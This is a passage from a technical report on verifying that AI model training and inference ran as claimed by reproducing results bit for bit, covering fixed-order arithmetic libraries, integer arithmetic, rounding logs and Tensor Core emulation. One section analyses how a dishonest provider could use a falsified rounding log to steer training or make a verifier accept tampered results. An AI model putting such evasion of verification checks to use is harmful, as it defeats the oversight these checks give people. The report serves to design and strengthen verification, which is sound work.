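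Developers can also correct for the mismatch without removing it. Importance sampling multiplies a token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. If the trainer gives a token 30% and the sampler gave it 20%, its contribution is multiplied by 1.5. Common versions cap this weight so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting each token separately doesn't account for the mismatch's effect on the text before it. Other remedies include using FP16 in both programs and, for mixture-of-experts models, recording which experts the sampler used and making the trainer use the same ones.

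Even with identical kernels, the sampler and trainer can differ because the sampler may be using slightly older weights. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gap from this delay grows with the size of the updates, while the numerical gap stays roughly constant during training.

The incentive therefore gives verifiers only limited help. A developer may decide that an approximate correction is good enough and takes less compute. Matching the two programs' probabilities also requires only that their forward passes match, so the backward pass can stay nondeterministic, which can make the weight updates impossible to replay exactly.

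### Restarts, replaced machines and changed clusters

A large training run rarely finishes without interruption. After each restart, the provider has to restore every item in the table above. Rerunning autotuning, or switching to a machine with a different chip or driver, can change the bits from that point on.

Changing the number of GPUs changes how the gradients are grouped when they are added. With 32 examples on eight GPUs, each GPU adds the gradients of four examples, and the system then adds the eight subtotals. On four GPUs, each subtotal covers eight examples. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model, a verifier with one GPU of the same type could reproduce the eight-GPU grouping by computing the eight subtotals one after another and adding them in the recorded order. This would take about eight times as long.

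To halve the data sent between GPUs, DeepSeek-V4's training randomly rounds each expert-layer gradient up or down to BF16. A value 30% of the way from one BF16 number to the next rounds up 30% of the time. The verifier needs the same random numbers to get the same gradients. After the exchange, each GPU uses FP32 to add the gradients it has received.

The system also responded automatically when the loss jumped, rolling training back a short way and switching temporarily to choosing experts with weights from several steps earlier. A verifier starting a replay during such a period would need those choices, or the old weights to recompute them, and an ordinary checkpoint might not contain either. The verifier would also need to know which steps the system had discarded and when it switched methods.

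A provider could make this easier by saving and committing to a checkpoint whenever it restarts, changes the cluster or switches modes. Each stretch between checkpoints would then use a single configuration.

The scheduler on DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt a reinforcement learning job at any time to free GPUs for more urgent work. Restarting unfinished answers from scratch would bias the training towards short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek's engineers note that deterministic, batch-invariant inference with the same random seed would solve this, because the model would write the same answer again. They chose a method that needs less computation, which saves each token to a log as the model generates it and resumes from the last saved token. A verifier could use the same log to repeat the weight update without generating the answers again.

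In some of these answers, the model runs commands on a computer, for example to test a program it has written. DeepSeek also logs each command and its result, so that an interrupted job can reuse the results instead of running the commands again. A verifier could replay the training step from this log to confirm that the weight update follows from the logged results, but would have to rerun the commands to check that the results were genuine.

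## Getting the same bits on different chips by fixing the arithmetic

A deterministic kernel fixes the order of additions on one type of GPU, but another type may run a different kernel, or round differently while running the same one. According to the documentation of Microsoft's *RepDL*, a library of reproducible operations for machine learning, multiplying two matrices, dividing by 10, and taking a square root in PyTorch can each give different results on different devices, even with the deterministic setting on.

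Division can give different results even though it involves no long sum, because software can compute it in more than one way. With three significant digits, 8 ÷ 3 is 2.67, but a program that multiplies 8 by the rounded reciprocal of 3 gets 8 × 0.333 = 2.664, which rounds to 2.66.

IEEE 754 recommends but doesn't require correct rounding for functions such as exp and log. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), the paper on Microsoft's library, points out that the log functions in the GNU C library and Intel's maths library differ in precision. This matters for language models because attention layers use exp to turn scores into weights.

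Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. FP32 stores values closer to zero than about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ as subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues note in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

A designer can fix all of these choices, use sums that don't depend on the order of addition, or replace floating-point numbers with integers.

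### One fixed order on every chip

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, fixes the order of all floating-point operations. To compute one entry of a matrix product, it starts at zero and adds the K products one at a time, from first to last. The entries don't depend on each other, so the GPU can still compute thousands of them at once.

RepOps also builds functions such as exp, sin and tanh from basic operations. A common way to compute exp(x) is to write it as 2ⁿ × exp(r), where n is a whole number and r is small, and to approximate exp(r) with a polynomial such as 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6. If every chip uses the same coefficients and the same order of operations, every rounding is the same, and so is any error in the result.

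Arun and colleagues adopted their approach to fixing the order of additions from the earlier RepDL. For functions such as exp, RepDL uses correct rounding, which returns the FP32 number closest to the exact answer. Two programs can then use different methods and still get the same bits.

The same formula can also be calculated in several ways. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts an average from a number, divides by a measure of spread, and multiplies by a weight. A library could divide the weight by the spread first, which changes the rounding. RepDL gives each version its own name, so a program has to specify which one it uses.

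The two libraries can still produce different results, because RepDL lets the compiler combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once, while the current version of RepOps does not. Either rule works, but the provider and verifier have to use the same one.

Adding the terms of each sum in sequence is efficient when there are more sums than cores. Xie and colleagues give the example of a layer in the image classifier ResNet-50 that has 802,816 separate sums per picture, while an A100 has 6,912 ordinary cores. Their argument is weaker for a language model generating one token for one user, because a layer with 4,096 outputs has only 4,096 sums and leaves about 40% of those cores idle. RepDL offers pairwise addition for such cases. Xie and colleagues say the library slows programs "mildly", but they give no measurements. Microsoft describes RepDL as a research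 project that covers only some of PyTorch's functions and isn't meant for production.

Arun and colleagues did measure RepOps. They compared it with PyTorch on three language models, with both programs using FP32.

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
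| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) |

DistilBERT has smaller matrices, so it has fewer sums to run at once. It also uses several operations that Arun and colleagues hadn't optimised. Their overhead figures for large matrix multiplications are inconsistent: less than 30% in the paper's introduction, 30–60% in a later section, and about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090 in the detailed tests.

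This version of RepOps ran on one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended it to CPUs, Apple's GPUs and clusters of NVIDIA GPUs. To match Apple's GPUs, the other chips now replace subnormal numbers with zero. A formula computes each random number from only the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the chip divides the work.

They used the library to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. They also fixed the order in which the machines add their gradients. Adding them in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method on two machines and 3.5 times as long on six.

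### Why fixed-order kernels may lose the Tensor Cores

A programmer can choose the order of a chip's instructions, but not how a Tensor Core adds the products inside a single instruction. The way it adds them varies between generations of chips, so running the same instructions in the same order doesn't guarantee the same bits.

RepDL and the first version of RepOps avoid the problem by supporting only FP32, which most GPUs handle according to IEEE 754. But this gives up a lot of speed. According to Badash and colleagues, the Tensor Cores in the A100 and H100 are at least ten times as fast as the ordinary cores for some calculations.

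The overheads in the table above don't include this loss, because the PyTorch baseline also ran in FP32. In a more realistic comparison by Donaghy and colleagues, with both systems using BF16 on one machine with eight H100s, standard PyTorch trained the model 12.2 times as fast as RepOps. They credit Tensor Cores for the higher speed of their 8-bit integer version, which suggests that the BF16 version largely does without them. They don't measure how much of the gap comes from losing the Tensor Cores and how much from less optimised kernels.

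### Sums that don't depend on the order

Another approach lets each chip add in whatever order is fastest, but makes the additions exact so that the order doesn't matter. In *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) divide the range of exponents into fixed bins. They cut each number into slices, one for each bin it overlaps, and keep a separate running total for each bin. A slice has fewer digits than the format can hold, which leaves room to add many slices without rounding.

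Suppose a format keeps three significant decimal digits and the four numbers to add are 5230, 41.6, −5190 and 7.38. Their exact sum is 88.98. Ordinary addition gives different totals:

- In the order given, 5230 + 41.6 rounds to 5270. Subtracting 5190 gives 80, and adding 7.38 gives 87.4.
- If the two large numbers come first, they give 40. Adding 41.6 gives 81.6, and adding 7.38 gives 89.0.
- If the two small numbers come first, they give 49.0. Adding 5230 gives 5280, and subtracting 5190 gives 90.0.

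With bins two digits wide, the numbers divide like this:

| Number | Hundreds and above | Tens and units | Tenths and hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5230 | 5200 | 30 | 0 |
| 41.6 | 0 | 41 | 0.60 |
| −5190 | −5100 | −90 | 0 |
| 7.38 | 0 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Total | 100 | −12 | 0.98 |

Each column's sum is exact in any order, because ten two-digit slices add up to at most 990 in the column's units, which fits in three digits. The last step adds the column totals from left to right, giving 88 and then 88.98, which rounds to 89.0.

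To save memory, the algorithm keeps only the bins for the largest exponents. If it kept only the first two columns here, the answer would be 88.0 in every order, which is reproducible but less accurate. With the default settings for 64-bit numbers, the error is usually much smaller than in an ordinary sum. When large numbers nearly cancel, the guaranteed limit on the error can be 2²⁹ (about 500 million) times smaller.

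The method also handles overflow. Suppose X is more than half the largest number the format can hold. An ordinary sum of X, X, 1, −X and −X can give plus infinity, minus infinity, "not a number", 0 or 1, depending on the order. The binned sum avoids overflow until the final conversion to an ordinary number, so it gives the same finite answer in every order. With the default settings that answer is 0 instead of the exact sum, 1, because 1 is too small compared with X to reach the bins that the algorithm keeps.

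The ReproBLAS library uses this method. Another library, ExBLAS, can keep every bit in a fixed-point number wide enough for the format's whole range. *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018) calls this number a long accumulator. For FP32, the accumulator needs 277 bits, plus a sign and some room for carries.

Ahrens and colleagues' method uses about nine floating-point and three bitwise operations for each number, where an ordinary sum uses one addition. How much these extra operations slow the sum depends on whether the chip is waiting for data. *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020) cites overheads of less than 2% on 16 processor cores and 8% on 512 for one set of reproducible summation algorithms. But Bombace and colleagues cite preliminary tests in which the binned method made a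 dot product take four times as long.

Matrix multiplication is a difficult case because it uses each number many times after loading it, so extra arithmetic adds more time. The binned method also stores six numbers for each running total instead of one, so fewer totals fit in a core's fastest memory. Xie and colleagues judged this kind of summation too inefficient for deep learning. It could still be useful for adding gradients across machines, which takes far fewer additions. If each GPU always computes the same subtotal, only the additions between GPUs need the slower method.

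### Why integers can be added in any order

The sum of two integers is an integer, so adding them requires no rounding. As long as every running total fits in the space available, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) both equal the true sum, and any other order gives the same result.

A signed 8-bit number lies between −128 and 127, so the product of two such numbers has a magnitude of at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, or 2¹⁴. When 4,096 (2¹²) of these products are added in any order, no running total can exceed 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, in magnitude. A signed 27-bit number can only hold values up to 2²⁶ − 1, so the accumulator needs 28 bits. The usual 32-bit accumulator can add 131,071 products without overflowing, even in the worst case.

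If a total does overflow, whether the order of addition matters depends on how the chip handles the overflow. Suppose an 8-bit accumulator adds 100, 50 and −60. Many chips wrap around, so 100 + 50 becomes −106, and subtracting 60 wraps back to the correct answer, 90. Wrapping gives the same bits in every order, although they would be wrong if the final sum didn't fit. Other chips or instructions cap the total at the largest value, so 100 + 50 becomes 127 and subtracting 60 gives 67, but subtracting 60 before adding 50 gives 90.

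Tensor Cores can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits. These sums are exact, so the order in which the hardware adds the products doesn't change the result. A system that fixes the arithmetic can therefore use Tensor Cores without matching their floating-point rounding.

### What quantisation leaves to fix

Model weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers) aren't integers, so the provider first has to quantise them. It chooses a scaling factor s and replaces each value x with the integer nearest to x/s. If the largest value in a list is 2.54, then s = 2.54/127 = 0.02 maps it to 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer. The value 0.731 becomes 37, which stands for 37 × 0.02 = 0.74.

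The scaling factor can make the result depend on other requests. If the list covers a whole batch and another user's request contains the value 5.08, the factor doubles to 0.04. The value 0.731 then becomes 18, which stands for 0.72. Exact integer sums don't prevent this, so the provider has to use fixed factors, calculate separate factors for each token, or record the batch.

After each multiplication, the program has to convert the wide sums back to narrower integers with a new scale. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) multiplies each sum by an integer m, divides by a power of two, and rounds halves away from zero. For a factor of 0.3, m could be 77 and the divisor 256, so a sum of 1,000 becomes 300.8 and rounds to 301. A larger m and divisor can bring the result closer to the correct value, 300. Every machine has to use the same m, divisor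 and rounding rule.

Functions such as exp have no exact integer form, so Karim's program, tritify, looks up exp and the activation function GELU in precomputed tables. It computes square roots for normalisation with an integer method. With 20-bit positions, the GELU table is off by at most 0.00005. The provider should give the verifier the finished tables and integer weights, because a machine that rebuilt them with its own floating-point functions might get different values.

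Karim ran an integer version of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on an Apple chip and an AMD processor, which use different instruction sets, and got the same hash of the logits on both. On a test with 512 tokens, the integer version chose the same top token as the floating-point version at 509 positions, and the other three were near ties. The integer version used weights of about 19 bits, so the result doesn't show how well an 8-bit version would do.

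In a larger test, three machines together ran GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters. They generated the same seven tokens as a single machine, with matching hashes after all 46 layers. This took 634 seconds including setup. Karim doesn't claim a speed advantage over ordinary floating-point inference. Whole models have matched only on ordinary processors, and the GPU evidence is limited to one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip.

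Matching bits don't guarantee the right model. An early version of tritify set a small constant in the normalisation layers of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, to 10⁻⁶ instead of the original 10⁻⁵. The integer arithmetic was still reproducible, so a provider and verifier who both ran this version would have got matching hashes, but it chose the same experts as the original model in only 45.5% of cases. With the correct constant, 508 of 512 choices matched.

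### Training with integers

Training is harder in integers because weight updates are often tiny. If an 8-bit weight moves in steps of 0.01 and each update is 0.0001, rounding to the nearest step discards every update. Gradients can also vary so much in size that a scale wide enough for the largest value is too coarse for the rest.

Open-1B therefore mixes integers with floating-point numbers. It stores its weights in BF16 and updates them in FP32, but converts them to 8-bit integers for most large matrix multiplications, including those in the backward pass. Before quantising the gradients, it applies a transformation that spreads extreme values across many numbers. This cut the error in the weight gradients from about 5% to 1%. Fixed-order floating-point kernels handle the remaining operations, including normalisation and the loss.

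The backward pass of attention uses BF16 but sums the gradients for the queries in 64-bit fixed point. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale, like money counted in cents. Once each core has converted its contribution, the additions are exact in any order. In principle, this avoids the waiting that slows deterministic attention kernels.

Donaghy and colleagues had to solve two problems caused by quantisation. An early 8-bit attention kernel rounded all the query gradients to zero, and another set of weights kept growing to compensate. The model also learned its scaling factors at first, and after about 2,000 steps some had drifted so far that gradients in the first layer grew out of control. Recalculating the factors from the weights at each step fixed this and added about 2% to the time per step.

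The table compares training speeds, in tokens per second, without the time for hashing.

| Version | 8 GPUs | PyTorch's advantage | 48 GPUs | PyTorch's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | – | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 12.2× | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 6.8× | 217,500 | 5.2× |

The gap is smaller on 48 GPUs partly because PyTorch spent more of its time waiting for a slow network. The gap might be larger on a cluster with a faster network. The actual run also hashed the model's state at every step, which slowed it to 169,400 tokens per second. PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as that.

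Quantisation also made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained in BF16 with PyTorch on the same data, so it typically gave the correct token about 18% less probability.

### Floating point emulated in software

A program can also do floating-point arithmetic using only integer instructions. To add 1230 and 23.4 with three significant digits, it writes them as 12300 tenths and 234 tenths, adds them to get 12534 tenths, and rounds the result to 1250. The binary version works the same way, with extra steps for signs, subnormal numbers and overflow. Every chip gets the same result from these integer instructions, so the program can imitate any number format and rounding rule on any chip. It still has to do the additions in a fixed order.

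This takes many instructions for each addition, so it is far too slow to run a large model. It could be practical for a judge that has to repeat only one disputed operation. Arun and colleagues point out that such a judge might be a program on the Ethereum blockchain, whose virtual machine has no floating-point instructions. They leave building one to future work.

### Choosing between the remedies

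| Remedy | Speed | Accuracy | Chips | What the provider has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order floating point | 1.6–4.7 times PyTorch's time in FP32; about 12 times its BF16 time on 8 H100s | Similar to ordinary floating point | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs with RepOps | Every kernel and mathematical function |
| Reproducible summation | Under 10% slower for some long sums, about 4 times as slow for dot products | Usually better than ordinary sums | Chips that follow IEEE 754 | Every sum that could change order |
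| Integer inference | No gain shown over floating point | 509 of 512 top tokens matched in one test | Two kinds of ordinary processor for whole models | The model's weights and all its operations |
| Integer and fixed-order training | 5–7 times PyTorch's BF16 time | Loss about 0.2 nats higher | The same as RepOps | The training method as well as the kernels |
| Software floating point | Far too slow for whole models | The same as the format it imitates | Any chip with integer instructions | Nothing, if only the judge uses it and the provider's arithmetic is fully specified |

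For training, the mixture of integers and fixed-order kernels in Open-1B has the strongest practical evidence, because Gensyn completed a full run with it. But at a fivefold slowdown, a run that takes three months with PyTorch would take more than a year on the same chips. That delay is a serious drawback for a commercial developer, even if the verifier replays only a few steps, because the provider has to use the slower arithmetic for the whole run.

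The provider also has to adopt fixed-order or integer arithmetic before the run starts. A verifier can't use RepOps to check hashes from a run that used cuBLAS, or integer arithmetic to check the logits of a BF16 model, because even an honest provider's bits would differ from the verifier's.

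## Recording or emulating another chip's rounding

Fixed-order libraries require the provider and the verifier to use the same slow arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues instead let each chip add in its own order, and the verifier uses a log of the provider's rounding to cancel the differences. Badash and colleagues imitate the provider's GPU in software.

### Which numbers need a record

Reordering a sum usually changes only its last bits. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compute each layer in a 64-bit format and round the results to FP32 before the next layer uses them, in both the forward and the backward pass. The 64-bit format has 52 mantissa bits and FP32 has 23, so rounding removes 29 bits, which contain nearly all of the noise between honest runs.

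Rounding alone fails when two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the midpoint between two neighbouring FP32 numbers. One chip then rounds up and the other rounds down, so the next layer starts from inputs that differ by a whole FP32 step.

To prevent this, the provider can record which way it rounded, and the verifier can copy the direction. But copying every direction would create new mismatches. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers:

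- The provider gets 7.48 and the verifier gets 7.52. The provider rounds down to 7, but the verifier would round up to 8. This number needs a record, so that the verifier takes 7 as well.
- The provider gets 7.03 and the verifier gets 6.98. Both round to 7, but the provider goes down and the verifier goes up. If the verifier copied "down", it would end up with 6, so this number must not have a record.

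The provider separates the two cases with a threshold, τ. It records "up" or "down" if its result is more than τ away from the number it rounds to, and "ignore" otherwise. With τ at 0.3, it records "down" for 7.48 and "ignore" for 7.03.

Let ε be the spacing between neighbouring numbers after rounding, and d the largest difference between the two chips' results. The rule always works if

d ≤ τ and d ≤ ε/2 − τ

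The first condition prevents false corrections like the one at 7.03. The second ensures that the provider records a direction whenever the two results straddle a boundary. When τ = ε/4, both conditions become d ≤ ε/4, the limit Srivastava and colleagues assume for differences between GPUs.

Their paper states looser conditions, d < ε and d < 2τ, which aren't enough for the algorithm as published. With ε at 1 and τ at 0.3, a provider's result of 7.32 and a verifier's result of 6.97 meet both. The provider records "down", and the verifier wrongly moves from 7 to 6. The condition d < 2τ would prevent this error if the verifier also ignored the record whenever its own result was within τ of a whole number, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

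The limit on d is based on tests rather than a proof, and a sum whose terms nearly cancel can break it. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1, −1 and 10⁻¹⁷ in that order gives 10⁻¹⁷, but adding 1 and 10⁻¹⁷ first gives 0. Rounding to FP32 leaves both results almost unchanged, and a record can move the verifier's result by only one FP32 step, which is far too little to make them match.

### Exact matches and large logs

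The method worked in every test that Srivastava and colleagues report. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs (a Titan Xp, an RTX 2080 Ti and an A40) and got identical weights for every pair of GPUs. Ordinary FP32 training diverged between the same GPUs, and so did 64-bit training with rounding but no log.

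| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Provider's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Results the verifier had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations and fit into one byte. Srivastava and colleagues also use a higher τ for operations whose results differ less between GPUs: 0.305ε for convolution and 0.499ε for normalisation. A higher τ produces more "ignore" entries, which compress better.

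Even so, the logs are too large for a big training run. The ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps, so its log would take about 7.5 TB. GPT-2's log takes about 39 KB per token. At that rate, the log for a run as long as Open-1B's, 400 billion tokens, would take 16 PB. A larger model would produce more results per token.

Almost all of this storage is wasted, since the verifier corrected fewer than one in four million entries. Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding away another five or six bits removed the need for corrections in the steps they measured, with little effect on the model's test loss. But the provider can't safely drop the log, because a single uncorrected result anywhere in the run would change every later hash.

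A provider could probably save storage by keeping only checkpoints and rerunning a segment on its own GPUs to recreate the log when a verifier asks for it. This works only if the provider's training is deterministic from run to run.

The 64-bit arithmetic is a bigger obstacle. Carson lists peak speeds for the H100 that are more than ten times lower in 64 bits than in 16 bits, and 64-bit numbers take four times the memory. The times in the table may not show even the smaller slowdown from switching from FP32 to 64 bits, because the paper doesn't say which format the baseline used. A provider could instead compute in FP32 and round to BF16, but that would remove only 16 bits instead of 29, so the two chips' results would fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary far more often. Srivastava and colleagues tested only the 64-bit version, and they leave training spread over many machines to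 future work.

### What a provider could do with a false log

Srivastava and colleagues consider a provider that knows which GPU the verifier will use. Wherever the two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the verifier will accept rounding in either direction, so n such cases let the provider choose among 2ⁿ models. They argue that this choice gives the provider little power, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. In their tests, the distance between final weights was 1.1 for different GPUs and 133.2 for different orders of the training data.

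These averages describe accidental differences, whereas a dishonest provider would make its choices deliberately. At 25 corrections a step, it would have about two million choices over the ResNet-50 run. But it can't see how a choice affects the finished model without training onwards from that point, so it could try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

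Their argument also assumes that the verifier copies a direction only when its own result is close to a boundary, but in the published algorithm only the provider applies the threshold. If the verifier computes 7.9 and the logged direction is "down", the verifier rounds to 7. A dishonest provider could therefore make the verifier round any of the 456 million results in a ResNet-50 step the wrong way.

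The verifier can prevent most of this by accepting a correction only if its own result is within d of a boundary. With d at 0.05, it would accept a correction if its result were 7.52 but not if it were 7.9. The provider could still lie about results inside that band, so the verifier needs a tight value of d for each kind of operation. The verifier can also count the corrections. If a step run honestly needs about 25, a step with thousands is suspicious.

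### Recovering a Tensor Core's arithmetic

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, uses no logs. It determines how a Tensor Core calculates by giving it inputs whose result depends on one hidden detail of its arithmetic. A single instruction multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks and adds the products to a block of running totals. Each output is therefore the previous total plus 16 products, a sum of 17 terms. The table shows the tests for FP16 on GPUs of the A100's generation.

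| Hidden detail | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Give a group of terms large values that cancel, and check whether the other terms survive | The total and the first 8 products form one sum, and the other 8 products join it afterwards |
| Internal precision | Compute 1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ for larger and larger c | The smallest term to survive is 2⁻²⁴ |
| Rounding during addition | Add three-quarters of 2⁻²⁴ to 1 − 1 | The result is 0, so the chip cuts off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value |
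| Normalisation | Compute 2.25 − 2.25 + 2⁻²⁴, with 2.25 as the product 1.5 × 1.5 | The small term survives, so the chip doesn't put products into standard form before adding them |
| Very small inputs | Multiply a subnormal number by a large one and add 2⁻²⁴ | The product keeps the subnormal number's reduced precision |
| Final rounding | Add 3 to 37,748,736, where FP32 numbers are 4 apart | The 3 disappears, so the chip also cuts off bits at the end |

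The H100 adds all 17 terms in one step and keeps one more bit. With BF16 inputs, the A100 follows the same steps as with FP16, and a running total can temporarily exceed FP32's range. For example, 2¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸ + 2¹²⁷ correctly gives 2¹²⁷, although FP32 can't hold 2¹²⁸.

Badash and colleagues wrote a program that carries out the same steps as the GPU on an ordinary processor. It covers FP16, BF16 and FP8 on three generations of NVIDIA chips, including the A100, L40S and H100. In 100,000 random block multiplications, its results matched the GPU's in every bit.

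### A product with two answers

The recovered steps help explain a result from Badash and colleagues, who report that the product of [65504, 1, −65504, 1] and [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001] is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The four terms are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001. The Tensor Core shifts them all to the scale of the largest, whose leading bit is worth 2¹⁵. The last bit it keeps is 24 places lower, worth 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that, so the chip cuts it off, and the two large terms cancel to give 0.

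This accounts for the L40S but not for the A100, because Badash and colleagues found the same structure in both generations. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the two generations the same FP16 arithmetic, after tests on an A100 and an RTX 4090, which is from the same generation as the L40S. The A100 may have run a kernel that added the two large terms first. With the H100's arithmetic, the result would also print as 0.0020, because the extra bit preserves 0.00098 of each small term, for a total of 0.00195.

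The example is therefore weak evidence that the two chips' Tensor Cores differ. If the kernel caused the difference, the example also contradicts Badash and colleagues' claim that the verifier needs to know only which GPU the provider used.

### From one instruction to a whole kernel

Badash and colleagues compared their program with kernels they had written themselves, so they knew the order of the instructions. A provider normally calls a library such as cuBLAS, which may split a long sum in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document.

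Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, describe FPRev, a tool that recovers this order without the source code. Like Yang and colleagues' test of cuBLAS, it uses a sum that contains a huge number, M, and its negative. The other numbers are all ones, so the result is the number of ones that joined after M and −M cancelled. For the inputs M, 1, −M and 1:

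- A kernel that adds from left to right gets M, then 0, then 1.
- A kernel that adds each half separately gets M and −M, and their sum is 0.

Repeating this with M and −M in other positions reveals the whole addition tree. For a sum of n numbers, this takes between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 runs of the kernel, which is between 4,095 and about 8.4 million runs for 4,096 numbers.

For PyTorch's FP16 matrix multiplication, FPRev found that the V100 adds 5 terms at a time, the A100 adds 9 and the H100 adds 17. The A100 and H100 figures agree with Hawkeye's. PyTorch's plain summation function added terms in the same order on all three GPUs.

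FPRev works only if the kernel always adds numbers in the same order for a given input shape, so it can't recover the order of atomic additions. The verifier would also have to repeat the tests for each shape and library version, on the provider's type of chip. FPRev recovers the order of additions but not how many bits the chip keeps, so the verifier would have to combine it with a model of the Tensor Core.

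A complete replay needs more than matrix products. Badash and colleagues mention an existing library that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates NVIDIA's approximations of functions such as exp. They leave attention, convolutions and running a whole model to future work.

### Other generations and vendors

MMA-Sim extends this imitation to AMD's Matrix Cores, the equivalent of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. It covers ten GPU architectures according to its abstract, but only nine appear in its tables and list of tests, seven from NVIDIA and two from AMD. The table below combines its FP16 findings with FPRev's.

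| Chip | Products added in one step | Bits kept below the largest term's leading bit | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Cut off |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | Cut off |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 25 | Cut off |
| AMD MI250X | 2, in a tree of pairs | Ordinary FP32 additions | Rounded to the nearest value |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | Cut off among the products, then rounded down when the running total joins |

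Rounding down means rounding towards minus infinity, which can give surprising results for negative numbers. On the MI300X, 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 gives −0.25. An instruction that cuts off the extra bits or rounds to the nearest value gives 0. A verifier with an NVIDIA chip would see a difference of 0.25 even though both chips had worked as designed.

Xie and colleagues found that for FP8, the H100 keeps 13 bits, while NVIDIA's newer B200 keeps 25. The 64-bit format is the easiest to emulate because, according to Khattak and Mikaitis, NVIDIA's Tensor Cores behave like a chain of standard IEEE 754 operations in that format.

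MMA-Sim matched the hardware on more than a million sets of random inputs for each instruction, except in the unused bits of some "not a number" results. A difference in those bits would still change a hash. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) adds a model of AMD's older CDNA 1 generation, in which the chip adds exactly and rounds only once. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that such exact sums give the same bits on any hardware if the final rounding is the same.

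All of these models come from testing chips as black boxes. Random tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a model could still differ from the chip in rare cases. A verifier also needs a chip to test. If a provider trains on its own private chip design, the verifier can't model it unless the provider lends the verifier a chip or publishes the exact arithmetic.

### How much an ordinary processor can replay

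Hawkeye took 47 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format. An H100 running at peak speed would need less than 0.2 milliseconds. Badash and colleagues argue that a slow replay is acceptable because the verifier does it only once, and they suggest that a GPU version would be faster.

Hawkeye in its current form could help a judge settle a dispute over a single matrix multiplication, but replaying whole training steps would require a much faster version. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to generate each token. At Hawkeye's measured speed, those operations take between five and six seconds, so one processor could check a 1,000-token answer in about an hour and a half. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, and a step may use 4 million tokens, so one step would take the same processor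 about two years.

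## Setting a tolerance for honest numerical noise

A verifier that can't reproduce the provider's bits at a reasonable speed can run the computation on its own GPU and accept a result that is close enough. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking language model inference, predicts that such statistical checks will remain necessary because providers use many types of GPU, custom kernels and different inference programs. These checks need a tolerance, the largest difference the verifier accepts as honest noise.

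### False alarms and missed tampering

A tolerance can fail in two ways. The verifier may reject an honest run because its noise was unusually large, which is a false alarm, or accept a dishonest run because the provider's change was small. Suppose the distance between two honest runs averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 1, and some kind of tampering raises the average to 14 with the same spread. If both distances follow a bell curve, the choice of threshold has these effects:

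| Threshold | Honest runs rejected | Tampered runs accepted | False alarms in 10,000 honest replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3% | 2.3% | about 230 |
| 13 | 0.13% | 16% | about 13 |
| 14 | 0.003% | 50% | fewer than 1 |

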